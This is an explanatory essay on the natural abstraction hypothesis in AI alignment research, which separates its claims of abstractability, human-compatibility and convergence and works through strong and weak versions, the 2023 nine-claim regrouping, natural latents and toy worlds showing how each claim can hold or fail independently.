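# The three claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence

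## What the hypothesis says and how it divides into three claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about where concepts come from. It claims that a few numbers can summarize nearly all the information that one part of the physical world carries about distant parts, that people's everyday concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that very different minds, including artificial ones, arrive at the same summaries. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), stated the hypothesis in its usual form in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which announced a research project.

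The standard example is a gas in a box. A sealed box of about four litres, at room temperature and ordinary pressure, holds about 10²³ molecules. Each molecule has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so a full description of the gas at one instant takes about 6 × 10²³ numbers. But predicting what a pressure gauge will read an hour later requires only the total energy of the molecules, the volume of the box and the number of molecules. For a gas of single atoms, such as helium, the pressure is two thirds of the energy divided by the volume, and the temperature follows from the energy per atom.

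The reason is chaos, in the mathematical sense. Molecules bounce off one another roughly like billiard balls, and each collision magnifies any error in direction. If the balls are ten diameters apart, the error grows about tenfold each time, so an error of a billionth of a radian becomes a total loss of direction after nine or ten collisions. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Predicting the large-scale motion therefore takes more and more decimal places of the starting positions, more than any instrument can measure. But collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, so a small error in the estimate of the total stays small. A later retelling of the example, *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, extends the point to any observer: even a superintelligence would measure the starting state with limited precision, so it would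 track the same conserved quantities as a human physicist, as far as the billiard-ball model fits the gas.

### Summaries, distance and independence

Energy, volume and particle number together form a summary of the gas. A summary is a function of the detailed system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. The dimension of a description is how many numbers it takes to write it down. The detailed system has a dimension of about 6 × 10²³, and the summary has a dimension of only three.

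The information a summary should keep depends on the questions it will be used to answer. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can be used to answer a given set of queries about a system. Wentworth had started from much the same idea in *Public Static* (2020), but saw that it was too permissive. A street map of New York can be used to answer questions about routes and distances, but not about potholes. But if we can choose the questions after seeing a description, it counts as a good abstraction of anything, because we can always choose questions it happens to answer.

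Wentworth's remedy was to fix the questions in advance by requiring them to concern things far away. One thing is far from another, in his sense, when many noisy variables stand between them, in space, in time or along a chain of causes. Wentworth illustrates this with an electrical circuit. Let X be a resistor, Y a capacitor elsewhere in the circuit, and Z the wires and air between them. The jostling of atoms in Z drowns out nearly all the detail of X before it can reach Y. Only a summary f(X) gets through, in this case the simple relation between the resistor's voltage and current. What counts as far depends little on physical distance. On a computer chip a few microns are enough, because noise within the chip drowns out the exact voltage in a wire over that distance, and only the zero or one that it encodes gets through. At a much larger scale, an astronomer who predicts the sun's path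 treats other stars as points with a mass, a position and a momentum.

The condition that a summary has to meet is then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

Someone who knows the summary of X can predict distant things, Y, exactly as well as someone who knows every detail of X. X and Y are conditionally independent given the summary, meaning that once the summary is known, the remaining details of X carry no information about Y. For example, learning where one molecule was an hour ago does not change the forecast of someone who has read the pressure gauge.

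*Public Static* carries the condition over from a single object to a whole system of parts. For two parts that lie far from each other it reads

P(X₁, X₂ | f₁(X₁), f₂(X₂)) = P(X₁ | f₁(X₁)) × P(X₂ | f₂(X₂)).

The summaries may depend heavily on each other. The zeros and ones in distant regions of a chip must do so for the chip to compute anything. The formula rules out any connection between the exact voltages in those regions beyond what is explained by the zeros and ones.

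Outside mathematics and programming, this holds only approximately. A chip treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a binary zero, but noise occasionally flips a bit. A summary can also fail when someone interferes with the system in an unusual way. For example, a model of fluid flow won't correctly predict what happens after someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it.

The condition doesn't limit the list's length, either. The complete list of 6 × 10²³ numbers satisfies it trivially, because it leaves nothing out. The hypothesis begins with a substantive claim about the world, that a far shorter list also satisfies the condition for the gas and for most other things.

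### The claims as Wentworth stated them

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis as follows.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary of far lower dimension than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries "are the abstractions used by humans" when they think and talk about everyday things.
- Convergence: many different cognitive architectures "learn and use approximately-the-same summaries".

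A cognitive architecture here means any design for something that builds an internal model of its surroundings, such as a brain or a neural network. The gas example fits all three claims. Three numbers are enough to summarize the gas. "Hot" and "cold" are ordinary words for something that can be computed from those numbers, and an alien physicist with finite instruments would have reason to track the same quantities.

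Most things are harder to summarize than a gas, and Wentworth's other examples mostly bear on abstractability. A gear consists of an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting how the gearbox behaves takes only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. A sled on a slope has billions of properties that could affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, but in practice an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets a consistent speed. Wentworth takes the sled as typical of science in general. This is a fair argument that short summaries exist, but it does not show that everyone would pick the same dozen variables, which convergence requires.

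The human-compatibility claim is strongly worded. In it, the summaries *are* the human abstractions, and the opening of the same post describes them as "exactly" the concepts people typically use. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, give a milder version, in which "most human concepts work this way".

Wentworth called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims and convergence a mathematical one. To test the first two, one would simulate something realistic in fine detail, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether it is low-dimensional and whether a person would recognise it. Convergence is mathematical mainly in how Wentworth hoped to settle it, with theorems that specify which learners will acquire which abstractions in which environments. Whether brains and neural networks learn the same summaries is as open to experiment as the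 other two claims, and Wentworth proposed training a system in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then looking for them inside the system. Wentworth also conceded that experiments would probably have to show which theorems are worth proving.

The ultimate aim was to build an "abstraction thermometer", an instrument that would identify the abstractions in any environment and output them in a standard form. Applied to the real world, it would either return recognisable objects and concepts or fail to.

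### Why the question came from AI research

Philosophers have long argued over natural kinds, the categories that follow real divisions in nature rather than human convention. Wentworth reached a similar question through a practical problem, described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, cars and other people, but physics describes the world in terms of particles and fields. An AI system meant to serve what people care about needs some link between these two descriptions, and nobody knows how to write that link down.

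People care about what statisticians call latent variables, quantities that a model infers and never observes directly. These variables belong to a person's model of the world, but the person means them to refer to things outside it. Telling the system to satisfy people's impressions would fail, because people want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, not just to look happy. Defining what people want directly over the physical state of the universe would also fail, because people had values long before anyone had heard of a quantum field, and hardly anyone cares about molecules as such.

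Human concepts sometimes refer to nothing. For example, someone may sincerely care about the happiness of ghosts. The concept "tree" looks more promising, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tree tells you something about others. An alien with a radically different model of the world could notice the same pattern. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from this example. If it is true, most human concepts have a definite counterpart in the physical world, and an AI system will have formed roughly the same concepts without anyone having to define them for it.

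The plainest version of the question, in *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), is whether a human and a robot looking at a tree each think of it as a thing at all and, if they talk about it, whether they are talking about the same thing. The post also criticizes writing on the subject for returning repeatedly to an enclosed gas, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. This gap is serious because the concepts that matter most to the original problem are the furthest from the gas example, which relies mostly on physics.

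### The 2023 regrouping

Others adopted the threefold division. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a December 2021 summary of the research, kept it with only small changes of wording. The most careful later treatment, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), instead sets out nine claims under three headings. Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote it after discussing the ideas with Wentworth.

Claim 0, which they also call abstractability, is the background claim that the universe allows good abstractions at all, meaning descriptions that work well despite being vastly smaller than what they describe. They regard some version of this claim as uncontentious.

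Claims 1a to 1d make up the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Claim 1a is that most such systems draw on the same fairly small stock of information. Different observers of a gear may attend to its speed, mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Claim 1b is that the abstractions in this stock are roughly discrete, rather than blending smoothly into one another. Claim 1c is that a general-purpose mind can learn any of these abstractions when it needs to, much as a person who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. Claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions, though there may also be natural abstractions that no human uses.

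The remaining four claims concern mathematical form. Under 2a, natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a turning gear shows how fast the whole gear turns, whereas the velocity of one atom is recorded nowhere else. Claim 2b is that particular formal definitions capture this redundancy, 2c is that most information in our universe is not redundant, and 2d is that locality, noise and chaos are the reasons most of it is not. Redundancy is closely related to distance, because information that travels far must pass through every layer on the way, and each layer holds a copy of it. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns what information can survive being passed along in this way.

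The two divisions line up only roughly.

| Threefold division | Nearest match in the 2023 list | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | 0, together with 2c and 2d | Claim 0 makes no mention of distance |
| Human-compatibility | The human half of 1d | 1d covers machine-learning models as well |
| Convergence | 1a, 1c and the machine half of 1d | 1a asks only that learners draw on a common stock, not that they all learn the same items |
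| No separate claim | 1b, 2a and 2b | Discreteness is an addition; the mathematical form is already part of what Wentworth means by a summary |

The word "abstractability" is the most likely source of confusion. Jenner, Lang and Chan use it to mean that good short descriptions exist (claim 0), which almost nobody would deny. Wentworth's claim is narrower and could more easily be false, because it specifies that the short descriptions contain the information that matters far away. Someone can therefore accept claim 0 without accepting abstractability in Wentworth's sense. Jenner, Lang and Chan point out this difference and discuss the narrower idea under 2d.

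A deeper difference is what each scheme defines first. The 2023 scheme calls an abstraction natural if many systems learn it, and treats its mathematical form as a separate question. Wentworth starts with the summaries of information at a distance that physics determines, then asks whether people and other learners use them. So if all learners agreed on concepts that had nothing to do with information at a distance, the universality hypothesis would be true and Wentworth's convergence claim would be false. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that work in this area often combines the claim that low-dimensional summaries exist with the claim that learners agree on them.

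The 2023 list is more precise than the threefold division. One of its authors later wrote that the list makes it easier to see which subclaims are obviously true and which are daring, and that Wentworth seemed to mostly agree with it. The following sections still use the threefold division, with Wentworth's narrower sense of abstractability, because it has a separate claim about the concepts people use. Claim 1d in the 2023 list covers both people and machine-learning models, and the evidence about each may support different conclusions.

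## Strong and weak versions of each claim

Several words in the three claims can be read loosely or strictly: "most" physical systems, "the" abstractions people use, a "wide variety" of architectures, "approximately" the same summaries. The hypothesis is close to common sense on a loose reading and almost certainly false on a strict one. Two people who disagree about it may be reading it differently.

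### Abstractability

A weak version of abstractability is that some physical systems have short summaries that predict distant things well. Nobody disputes this, since a gas in a box is such a system. Wentworth's version covers most physical systems, and its strength depends on what counts as a system and what counts as short. A full one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10¹² bits, and its owner might send any of them to the other side of the world, so the summary has to include them all. That is a tiny fraction of the number of atoms in the disk, so the disk fits Wentworth's wording, but nobody could take in such a long summary. In his slides, Wentworth is more cautious about systems, claiming only that we can pick chunks of the world whose summaries are low-dimensional. This allows for any number of badly chosen chunks that have no such summary.

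Versions of abstractability also differ in the distances they cover. The speed of a gear is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information long before it could reach another galaxy. *Natural Abstractions* points out that Wentworth's theorems often concern the limit of infinite distance, whereas most interesting concepts belong to moderate distances. In a strong version of abstractability, a short summary would therefore exist at every distance that anyone cares about. It is an open question whether these summaries form a few separate levels or change smoothly as the distance grows.

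The strongest version adds that the summary is unique, which a theorem proves under certain conditions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent of two parts of a system as a variable that makes the parts independent of each other once you know it, and that you can work out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of it, and once you know it, the details of one chunk tell you almost nothing about those of a distant one. Any two natural latents of the same parts contain the same information, because you can compute each from the other.

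But many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts share some quantity exactly and are otherwise independent. Whether one exists also depends on how we divide the system. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either position reveals which side they are on, so the two positions share information. We could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. These share no information, because knowing the separation doesn't help predict the side. *Natural Abstractions* uses this example to argue that the theory needs a right choice of variables and has no way to find it. Until someone supplies that choice, a natural latent is unique only relative to a chosen description.

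### Discreteness, and useful versus unique abstractions

Even a unique summary may not determine which concepts a learner will form. A turning gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T. One learner might have a concept for each, while another might track only a mixture, aω + bT, for some fixed numbers a and b. If a and b are both 1, the second learner cannot distinguish a gear at 10 turns per second and 20 degrees from one at 5 turns per second and 25 degrees, because the mixture equals 30 for both. Changing a and b gradually produces a continuum of such mixtures, each keeping slightly different information.

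Discreteness (1b in the 2023 list) is the claim that most learners use separate concepts, with no continuum of near-copies between them. In Wentworth's strong version, a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different from it. *Natural Abstractions* makes the weaker claim that learners with different values and surroundings may find slightly different versions of a concept best, so each concept is a little ambiguous, but not so much that neighbouring concepts blend. Similarly, two clustering programs might draw the edges of a group of data points differently and still agree that there are six groups.

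The uniqueness theorem for natural latents does not establish discreteness. A learner that tracks ω + T and ω − T has the same information as one that tracks ω and T, because each pair determines the other. The theorem treats the whole summary as a single variable, so it does not distinguish between the two pairs. *Natural Abstractions* makes this criticism of the mathematics in general as it stood in 2023, which defined all the redundant information at once and never divided it into items.

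*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* says that, if the hypothesis is true, we can specify human concepts "precisely and unambiguously". That requires concepts to be at least approximately discrete, which is not one of the post's three claims. Wentworth defended this assumption in the discussion that followed, arguing in part that people learn new words from a few examples.

In the same discussion, John Maxwell proposed splitting the hypothesis in two. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that there are few enough good summaries of the world that a system which learned many of them would probably learn ours too. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that there is a single natural set of summaries, which for science would mean one natural theory of each phenomenon. Maxwell accepted only the useful version and took the existence of competing scientific schools as evidence against the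 unique one.

Discreteness is compatible with both the claim that one summary is uniquely correct and the weaker claim that a summary is useful. If learners choose from a few quite different summaries, each may be useful, but none is uniquely correct. If the summaries instead formed a continuum of mixtures, none could be uniquely correct. The weaker claim would also be harder to apply because there would be no finite list to search, although a close enough mixture might be good enough.

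Uniqueness can also hold to intermediate degrees. Condensation is Sam Eisenstat's mathematical theory of how descriptions of the world divide into concepts. *Research directions in condensation* sets out three degrees of agreement between two models of the same data. Under the strictest conditions, the latent variables of the two models correspond one to one. Under weaker conditions, the latents of one model fall into groups, and each group pairs with a single latent of the other. Under the weakest conditions, a few latents in either model are enough to determine any given latent in the other.

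A random walk, in which a point moves one unit left or right at each time step, shows why even the weakest kind of agreement is useful. Suppose two people each summarize a walk by recording its position at a few widely spaced times, then add positions at times in between for more detail. If they choose different times, their records won't match one to one. But a few entries in one record usually give a fairly reliable estimate of any entry in the other, so each person's concepts are far from arbitrary even though they aren't unique.

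### Human-compatibility

The weakest version of the human-compatibility claim is that some human concepts are summaries of information at a distance, and "hot" is enough to show this. The strongest version is that all human concepts are, but the concept of a ghost is a counterexample. Wentworth's main statement of the claim is close to the strongest version, but the closing summary of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* covers only "most" high-level concepts. "Most" is more plausible, though it is unclear how to count concepts. The proportion that qualify could be quite different for all the nouns in a dictionary, the words people use most often, and the concepts people care about most.

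The meaning of human-compatibility also depends on whether a "concept" is a definition or the intuitive notion behind it. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land to an indefinite height, and had to change when aeroplanes arrived. This looks like a concept that depended on human convenience. Wentworth answered that people are bad at defining their concepts, and that the law had revised a definition while the concept stayed the same. This is reasonable, but it makes human-compatibility harder to refute, because a critic then has to show that an intuitive notion, which is not written down, departs from the summary.

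Claim 1d in the 2023 list does not include the converse claim, that people already use every natural abstraction. Nobody had a concept of entropy before the nineteenth century, although entropy is as much a property of a gas as its temperature is. But claims 1c and 1d together imply that people would pick up a missing concept once they encountered the thing it describes, unless the concept was too complex for a human brain.

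Wentworth gives the pattern of DNA shared by many similar trees as an example of a natural abstraction too complex for anyone to hold in mind. The pattern helps to predict trees all over the world, and people can still refer to it and work out how to estimate it. Human-compatibility could therefore be true without exception even if machines had many natural abstractions that no person had ever used.

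### Convergence: which learners, and how much they share

The narrowest version of convergence covers neural networks of similar design, trained on similar data. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends an only somewhat broader version, in which learners agree when they face similar data, pressures and tasks, and few solutions are available. Such agreement can be real but still break down when the architecture or the training changes. One reply to the post argued that learners should need to share only the nearly universal pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, and that convergence loses the strength that makes it interesting if they have to share more.

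Wentworth's own answer, as *Natural Abstractions* reports it, is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A distributed system spreads its work over many parts. Local selection pressures build a system through small changes and keep those that help, as in evolution or the training of a neural network by gradient descent. Brains and neural networks both qualify, but a program that someone designed from first principles might not.

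Wentworth considers this standard stricter than requiring that a concept be useful to a wide variety of agents, because a search that proceeds in small steps may never find a useful structure. He considers it looser than requiring that certain tasks be impossible without the concept. The strongest version would cover all capable minds, however they came about.

The versions also differ in how much learners share. Under claim 1a, most learners draw on subsets of one fairly small set. Two learners may still have nothing in common, since one might track only the gear's speed and the other only its temperature. Claim 1c is stronger, since under it every general-purpose mind can learn the whole set. No one seems to defend the extreme version, in which every such mind actually uses the whole set. Wentworth accepts that an alien who observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would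 probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien who had never seen the Earth.

### What counts as the same abstraction

The loosest test of convergence is whether different learners make about the same predictions and recommend the same actions. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post asked whether convergence could mean only this. Wentworth said no, because the hypothesis concerns the structures that systems use internally, and systems with very different structures can behave identically. Wentworth and Lorell associate this old philosophical problem with W. V. O. Quine.

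A second test is equal information. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between the parts. The theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. To prove the "only if" half, suppose Bob's latent is a complete record of one part. A record of either part trivially accounts for the connection, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each part alone.

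For example, suppose someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500. Alice's latent is the bias, and Bob's is a list of the first 500 rolls. Bob's list gives a good estimate of the bias, but the list can't be recovered from the bias, so translation works only from Bob to Alice. When both latents are natural, translation works in both directions.

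"Works" here means only that a translation exists. *Natural Abstractions* shows that such a translation can be infeasible to compute, using the example of a one-way permutation, a function f that shuffles a set of values and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. One standard candidate raises a fixed number to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With the number 3 and the prime 7, the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which is easy to reverse with a small table. With a suitable prime a thousand digits long, there is no known feasible way to reverse it on an ordinary computer. X and f(X) carry the same information, because each value of one corresponds to a single value of the other. But if one learner stored X and another stored f(X), nobody could feasibly recover the first learner's concept from the second's.

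People who say that two minds share a concept usually make the stronger claim that translating between them is fairly easy. Researchers often test for this in neural networks by looking for a linear map, in which each number in one network's representation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which such a map must exist for a broad family of models, including language models that predict the next word. If two of these models assign exactly the same probabilities to every answer, and their final-layer representations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, an invertible linear map connects those representations.

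The guarantee fails when the predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved this by rearranging a model's clusters of inputs along with the matching answers. Both versions of the model still give almost all the probability to the same answers, and differ only in the tiny probabilities they give to wrong ones. As the probability of the top answers approaches one, the average difference between the predictions shrinks towards zero, but no linear map connects the two arrangements. They also found dissimilar representations in some networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

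Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" in a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. When students learned to match the teacher's probabilities, human concepts that a simple linear test could read from the teacher became much harder to read from the student. Matching the raw scores from which the teacher computes its probabilities preserved these concepts much better. Separately trained networks rarely make exactly equal predictions, so good agreement in behaviour is weak evidence that their representations are easy to translate into each other.

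The strictest test requires two networks to compute the same features in the same way. *Natural Abstractions* notes that interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of the universality hypothesis extends to circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out a computation. Two networks can fail this test even when a perfect linear map connects them, because the map may mix many neurons so that no single neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other.

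The table sets out the range for each claim, with a separate row for each way in which convergence can vary.

| Claim | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Some systems have short summaries of what matters far away | Most systems do, given well-chosen boundaries | Most systems do, at every distance that matters, and the summary is unique |
| Discreteness | Some natural abstractions are clearly separate | Each is slightly ambiguous, but they do not blend | No two are near-copies |
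| Human-compatibility | Some human concepts are such summaries | Most are | All are |
| Convergence: which learners | Similar networks with similar training | Distributed systems produced by local selection pressures | All capable minds |
| Convergence: how much they share | Each learns a subset of one set | Each can learn the whole set when needed | Each uses the whole set |
| Convergence: what counts as the same | Equal predictions | Equal information or, more strictly, easy translation | Equal internal form |

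## How each claim can hold or fail without the others

Abstractability is the claim that short summaries exist. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* words human-compatibility and convergence as claims about those summaries. Taken literally, both therefore fail wherever abstractability fails, no matter how well people and machines agree. To judge each claim on its own evidence, we need versions that don't depend on one another.

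- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a list of numbers far shorter than a full description contains everything about the system that helps to predict distant things.
- Human-compatibility: people's everyday concepts keep information that helps to predict distant things and leave out the rest, whether or not the complete list of such information is short.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners in the same surroundings arrive at approximately the same concepts, whether or not those concepts help to predict anything distant.

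Abstractability can hold even if human-compatibility and convergence fail, because it doesn't depend on them. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the example of a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The route through the Bay Area affects the Los Angeles end of the trip only through the choice of highway and the rough time of arrival, whether or not any driver has ever thought about it.

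The third claim, as stated here, is weaker than Wentworth's version because agreement on anything counts. It is close to the universality hypothesis in the 2023 list. Wentworth's stronger version will be called convergence on the world's summaries.

### World A: one shared value

In a simple example, 1,000 cells sit in a row. Each contains the sum of a value M that all the cells share and noise unique to that cell. M and the 1,000 noise values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The left 500 cells are the system, and the right 500 are the distant things to predict.

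Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* shows how to find the length of the summary for worlds of this kind. The method builds a matrix from the covariance of every left cell with every right cell, which measures how much the two vary together, and counts the matrix's non-zero singular values. Each of these values gives the strength of a separate link between a weighted sum of the left cells and a weighted sum of the right cells, so the count is how many numbers the summary needs.

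In world A, a left cell and a right cell share only M, so every covariance between the two halves is 1. A 500 by 500 matrix of ones has a single non-zero singular value, 500. The corresponding weighted sum gives every cell the same weight, so the summary is the mean of the left half. With no observations, the best guess for a right cell is 0, with an average squared error of 2. Seeing all 500 left cells reduces the error to about 1.002, and knowing only their mean reduces it by the same amount, so abstractability holds.

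Suppose that a people live among the left cells, and that their words name differences between single cells, such as how far cell 1 is above cell 2. Subtracting one cell from another cancels M and leaves only noise, so the difference has no covariance with any cell on the right. A language with 499 such words, one for each pair of neighbours, would describe the left half completely except for the one number that matters on the right. Human-compatibility therefore fails, although the differences may matter a great deal to these people if they never deal with the right half.

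Convergence can fail in world A too. A learner with enough memory can store all 500 values, never compute the mean, and forecast just as well. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a program that plays a small pixel game and needs no categories if it can store a separate rule for each pixel. A learner rewarded only for reporting cell 7 will store cell 7. That value predicts the right half poorly, with an average squared error of 1.5, but the learner isn't rewarded for predicting it better.

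A third kind of failure comes from limits on computation. Suppose the right half displays a number x and the left half displays f(x), where f is a one-way permutation as described earlier. The number on the left then determines everything on the right, so abstractability holds, but no learner could feasibly use that number to predict the right half.

The more common such learners are, the more they count against convergence. In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth agreed that it would falsify the hypothesis if learners with different goals and limits didn't converge, provided they had fairly general-purpose capabilities. This condition excludes the learner that only reports cell 7, but not the one that stores everything. However, storing everything is feasible only because world A is tiny, and no learner could store the position and velocity of every molecule in a box of gas.

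Even learners that all use a mean may not share exactly the same concept. Suppose Alice sees only the left half and Bob only the right. Each can estimate M from 500 cells, but pooling their cells would halve the remaining variance. This gives half a bit of information about M, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses the example of two people who each watch a separate run of rolls of the same biased die to show that this gap stays at about half a bit however long the two records are. Still, Alice's mean and Bob's typically differ by only about 0.06, whereas M typically differs from 0 by about 1. Convergence can therefore require only that learners' concepts be approximately the same, even in a world this simple.

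Approximate agreement can also hide a difference. Suppose one learner tracks the mean of all 500 left cells and another tracks the mean of the first 50. The two means have a correlation of about 0.99, so an experimenter who only observed the world without intervening would probably conclude that the learners had the same concept. But if the experimenter adds 10 to each of the first 50 cells, the first learner's number rises by 1 and the second learner's by 10.

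### World B: 500 separate values

In world B each left cell has one partner on the right. Each pair shares its own value, with variance 1, and each cell adds its own noise as before. The covariance matrix is now the identity matrix, so its 500 singular values all equal 1.

In world B, no small summary of the left half keeps most of the information the two halves share. Knowing a left cell reduces the error about its partner from 2 to 1.5, and a summary that leaves out that cell loses the whole improvement. A summary of ten numbers keeps only 2% of the shared information. The two halves share about 104 bits in world B and only about 4 in world A, but the shared information in world A all fits into one number.

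World B is as mathematically sound as world A, so no theorem about probability in general could prove abstractability. Wentworth once described the claim as "basically proven", though he noted that the dimension of the summary still had to be addressed. Jenner, Lang and Chan rightly objected in *Natural Abstractions* that dimension is the whole content of the claim, and that short summaries exist in our universe but not in every mathematical structure.

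Human-compatibility can hold or fail in world B. It would hold if people had 500 words, one for each left cell, because every word would carry information about something on the right. Now suppose each cell also has a random colour, unrelated to anything else. If people had words only for the colours, the claim would fail, because their concepts would carry no information about anything far away.

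Whether learners agree in world B depends on their memory. Learners that have to predict any right cell on demand, and have room for all 500 values, must keep all of them, so they end up with the same information. Ample memory had the opposite effect in world A, where it allowed a learner to do without the mean.

If each learner is limited to ten numbers and all the cells matter equally, any ten cells are as good as any other ten. Two learners that choose at random will share no cells about 82% of the time. Ten suitably independent mixtures of cells would work equally well, so there is a continuum of equally good summaries, and discreteness also fails.

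If links differed in strength, learners could at least rank them. *Introduction*, the first post in a series on natural latents in bell-curve worlds, previews a result that the best approximate natural latent keeps the strong links and drops the weak ones. As two observers move apart and their links weaken, the concept they share should lose components one at a time rather than gradually blur. In world B all 500 links are equally strong, so learners can't use this rule to choose which ones to keep.

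The learners would converge, even without abstractability, if they had the same bias. Suppose that all of them have eyes that detect only the first ten cells on the right, or that all of them earn rewards only for predicting those cells. Each will then store the same ten numbers. The convergence would not extend to a learner with different eyes or different rewards.

Wentworth included distance in the definition so that the questions a summary must answer would not depend on the learner. A defender of the hypothesis therefore can't argue that a ten-number summary exists for these learners just because it answers all their questions.

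Wentworth's proposed convergence experiment would simulate a world like A. As a control, the same learners, limited to ten numbers, could be trained in a world like B. If they still agreed, the agreement would have to come from the learners themselves.

### The eight combinations

Each claim is about most systems, most concepts or a wide variety of learners, so it can be true of one subject and false of another. The table gives a toy example of each combination and a real subject that might fit it.

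| Abstractability | Human-compatibility | Convergence | Toy version | Plausible real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds | World A: everyone uses the mean | The temperature of a gas |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | World A: people use the mean, and other learners store various single cells | The shapes of everyday objects |
| Holds | Fails | Holds | World A: people name differences, and all other learners use the mean | "Animal", in the sense that excludes people |
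| Holds | Fails | Fails | World A: people name differences, and other learners store various single cells | Gravity |
| Fails | Holds | Holds | World B: everyone has room for all 500 values | A telephone directory |
| Fails | Holds | Fails | World B: everyone keeps a different ten values | Human societies |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | World B: everyone names the same ten colours | Star signs, among English speakers and language models trained on English |
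| Fails | Fails | Fails | World B: everyone names different colours | Fortune-telling in different cultures |

In the second row's example, people classify objects mainly by shape, which also helps predict how an object will roll, stack or fit through a door. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* cites a finding that image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture.

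Navigation might belong in the same row. Two numbers are enough to give a boat's position, and both Polynesian and Western navigators reach land reliably. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* described the traditional Polynesian method, in which the navigator pictures a third island and tracks its position against the stars during the voyage. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. Both kinds of navigator may well have equivalent information about where the boat is. If so, convergence passes the test of equal information but fails the test of easy translation.

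The third row relies on an argument in Richard Nisbett's book *The Geography of Thought*, which *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* also cites. Nisbett suggests that evolution was harder to accept in the West than in the East because Western thought divides humans from animals. A learner that had to predict anatomy or disease would presumably group people with the other apes.

Wentworth mentions infrared light as an abstraction that became useful to people as their capabilities grew. It doesn't belong in this row because, as with entropy, the fact that people once lacked the concept doesn't count against human-compatibility.

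*Abstractions are not Natural* uses gravity as an example. General relativity may be, in some objective sense, the right way to think about gravity, but an agent might not care about the subject, might lack the mathematics, or might have goals for which Newton's theory is enough. The everyday idea that things fall because they are heavy differs from both theories.

Real examples for the lower half of the table are harder to find, because nearly everything has a summary far shorter than a list of its atoms. We find them only by starting from a description that already omits the atoms. A telephone directory, for example, is then almost exactly world B. Each entry gives the number of one distant telephone, no shorter list would cover them all, and anyone who needs to be able to call every one of them has to keep the same entries.

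It is more debatable whether a handful of variables is enough to describe a society. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, John Maxwell called the social sciences a notable exception to that rule. Rival schools of social science use different sets of variables, and each set has some predictive power.

The seventh row uses star signs as its example because nobody knows a short list of numbers that predicts how a person's life will go, and star signs don't predict it either. A language model trained on English text still learns the twelve signs, because they help it predict what people write. Maxwell made a similar point about photographs with English captions. A system that has to predict the captions must learn to describe pictures in English-language concepts, whether or not those concepts match the summaries that exist in the world itself.

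### The logical links that remain

Human-compatibility follows if a wide variety of learners converge on the world's summaries and people are among those learners, as in claim 1d of the 2023 list. The case in the third row of the table can then occur only for a subject on which people don't converge with the other learners.

The inference needs Wentworth's stronger version of convergence. In the seventh row, people do belong to a class that agrees, but what it agrees on is useless at a distance. The inference also has to be made separately for each concept. Another commenter on Wentworth's post expected the concept "tree" to depend mostly on trees, but "justice" to depend heavily on people's innate social instincts, which have a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. People could therefore belong to the class for "tree" but not for "justice".

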